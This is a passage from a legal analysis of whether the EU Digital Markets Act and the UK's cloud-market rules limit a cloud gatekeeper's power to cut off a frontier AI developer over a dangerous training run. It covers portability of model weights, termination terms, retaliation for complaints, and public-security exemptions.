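The DMA covers services provided to business users established in the EU and to end users established or located there, so a French developer could rely on it, but a Californian developer renting from an American cloud generally could not. C might also argue, as it could under the Data Act, that a data centre leased entirely to L is not a cloud service.

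### Switching and data portability

Article 6(6) bars a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between applications and services they reach through its platform. Kirkwood suggests that the article could help customers unbundle software sold with a cloud. It might also apply if C made it technically difficult for L's customers to move from C's model to L's on the same cloud. But it does not require C to keep L on the cloud, and it does not clearly cover switching from one cloud to another.

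Article 6(9) is more useful to L because it requires a gatekeeper to let end users take their data free of charge, with continuous and real-time access. A developer that sells a model through C's cloud is probably a business user rather than an end user, but Article 6(10) gives business users a similar right to the data they provide or generate. L could use one of these articles to request the saved copies of its half-trained model, though nobody seems to have tested either on a model.

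This could disrupt C's plan to use the Data Act's two-month notice period to have a suspended model examined, because the DMA's portability duties have no notice period. L could demand its model on the first day, and C would have to argue that a valid suspension also suspended L's right to the data. The text does not settle that point. It is also unclear whether L would still count as a user after C ended the contract, so L should request the model as soon as C threatens to cut it off.

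Neither portability duty stops C from ending service. L could leave with its model and still have nowhere to run it.

### Termination conditions

Article 6(13) looks more promising for L at first. It forbids gatekeepers from having disproportionate general conditions "for terminating the provision of a core platform service" (the DMA's term for services such as clouds and search engines). L could argue that this covers C's right to drop customers on 30 days' notice, since C provides the service.

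The preamble, however, describes gatekeepers that make it hard for users to unsubscribe, and it says that closing an account should be no more complicated than opening one. Faisal reports that when the Commission announced the designations, a Commission official similarly said that providers cannot, for example, impose disproportionate financial penalties or data retention periods on customers who want to end their contracts. Article 6(13) therefore probably protects only customers who choose to leave.

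Even if a court accepted L's reading, C would have to defend only its general terms, not the particular cutoff. A clause would probably be proportionate if it set a published threshold, required C to give the customer reasons, and provided for a short suspension before termination. A clause that let C cut off any customer immediately would be harder to defend. If L had negotiated its own contract, C would argue that those terms were not "general".

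The Article could save L a lot of money if L left voluntarily. The Data Act lets providers charge early termination penalties, which came to $600 million in the earlier example. The DMA's preamble says gatekeepers should not demand additional fees when contracts end. L could cite that sentence, though it is not a binding duty, to argue that a $600 million penalty is disproportionate.

### Retaliation for a complaint

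Article 5(6) comes closest to restraining a cutoff. A gatekeeper may not directly or indirectly prevent or restrict users from complaining to a public authority or court that the gatekeeper has broken the law. The preamble gives the unjustified closing of a business user's account as an example of what users might want to complain about. A retaliatory cutoff should count as an indirect restriction, because customers would stop complaining if C could switch off any customer that did.

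Suppose L tells the Commission in March that C is using L's confidential data to improve its own model. In April C stops L's run, saying it is dangerous. L would point to the timing, and C would need evidence that its concern was independent of the complaint. A safety assessment dated February would help C a great deal, but one that C's managers ordered the day after they heard about the complaint would hurt its case.

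L cannot make itself immune by filing a complaint whenever it expects a cutoff, because Article 5(6) protects the complaint but still lets C act on a danger it would have acted on anyway. Article 13(6) also bars a gatekeeper from degrading its service to users who exercise their rights under the DMA, so C would have trouble explaining a suspension that began just after L asked to export its data.

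Article 6(2) also limits how C can use what it learns while investigating L, because it forbids gatekeepers to use business users' non-public data to compete with them. C can examine L's chip usage to decide whether a run is dangerous, but it could not pass what it learned to the team that sells C's own model.

### Fair access and the third investigation

A duty to give business users fair access would help L more than any of these. Article 6(12) contains one, but it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, not cloud services.

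The Commission could change that. When it opened the investigations of AWS and Azure, it opened a third into whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair and anticompetitive practices in cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025)). That investigation was still under way in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The Commission has until May 2027, 18 months after the investigation opened, to report.

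Article 12 lets the Commission extend a duty from some types of platform to others without a new law, although the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission could add cloud services to Article 6(12) this way. A completely new duty, such as one to give reasons before dropping a customer, would probably need legislation. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, has mentioned interoperability as a possible future requirement. It would make it easier for customers to leave a provider but would not stop the provider from cutting them off.

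Even an extended Article 6(12) would leave C considerable freedom. The article requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory general conditions of access, but according to the preamble, it "should not establish an access right". C could keep a rule against dangerous training runs if it applied the rule to every developer. L would win if C had enforced the rule only against its own competitors.

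### The exemption for public health and public security

Article 10 lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from a particular duty on grounds of public health or public security. It can act on its own initiative or on a reasoned request, and must decide within three months of receiving a complete request (Prighter, *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*). A gatekeeper cannot exempt itself, and its request must name the duty and the service concerned. The European Commission (2023) publishes a template for the required information.

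C would not usually need an exemption to stop L's run, because none of the duties clearly forbids that. It might need one to prevent L from moving its model elsewhere. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, C could ask the Commission to suspend the portability duty for that model. Three months is far too long to wait, but in urgent cases the Commission can suspend a duty provisionally while it considers the request.

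A credible risk of a biological attack should qualify as a matter of public security. The harder question is whether an exemption can cover just one customer's model. Article 10 allows the Commission to exempt a gatekeeper "in whole or in part" from a duty in relation to a service. The Commission might read "in part" to allow such a narrow exemption, or it might conclude that the power was meant for problems that affect a whole service. It must consider the effects on third parties, including L, and it can attach conditions. For example, it could allow C to hold the model for two weeks and require C to preserve it.

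An exemption would not release C from the Data Act or Article 102, but it would be useful evidence in a case under either, because an authority would have accepted that the danger was serious. Hilti lost its case partly because it never asked an authority for such a ruling.

C has less protection if it acts before the Commission answers. The DMA's duties on portability and termination have no clause letting a gatekeeper take necessary and proportionate steps to protect its system, though several of its other duties do, such as those on opening phones to outside app stores. Colangelo (2025), in *Living Dangerously*, argues that the Commission should look for ways of complying that promote competition while keeping an adequate level of security. That approach would support a short delay while C checked that a request to export a model came from L. It would give C less support for acting on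 the danger the model posed to the public after export, because Colangelo is concerned with the security of the platform itself.

### The United Kingdom's cloud inquiry

The DMA and the Data Act do not apply in the UK. The country's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and Google much less. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider each year. The CMA concluded that egress fees and technical barriers discouraged customers from switching or using several providers, and that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for AWS and Google to compete.

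The low switching rate is good evidence that ordinary customers are locked in, though some may stay because they are satisfied. It provides little evidence about frontier developers, which negotiate large contracts and often use several clouds. The CMA did not find that AWS or Microsoft controlled the supply of large training clusters.

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft strategic market status, the UK's nearest equivalent to gatekeeper designation. It did not ban egress fees itself. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give strategic market status to a large company that has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. The CMA then writes requirements for that company, whereas the EU applies one list of duties to all gatekeepers.

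The CMA appears to have taken a more gradual approach since then. In March 2026 it announced plans to investigate Microsoft's business software, and for the time being it relied on voluntary changes by AWS and Microsoft to egress fees and interoperability. If that is still so, neither provider has special duties in the UK, and a British developer that lost its cluster would have to rely on its contract or on the UK's law against abuse of dominance, which resembles Article 102.

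Designation could eventually restrain a cutoff more directly in the UK than in the EU. The 2024 Act lets the CMA require a designated company to give users an explanation and reasonable notice before making changes that materially affect them. The CMA can also forbid the company from unfairly restricting whether or how people use its service. Such a rule could apply to C's decision to drop L even if L had never asked to leave.

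C could then claim an exemption for conduct whose benefits to users outweigh its harm to competition. The Act refers to benefits to users or potential users of the service, so C could easily claim the exemption for a cutoff that protected its other customers' files. C would have more trouble justifying a cutoff that protected the public at large, unless the CMA wrote a public safety exception into the requirement itself.
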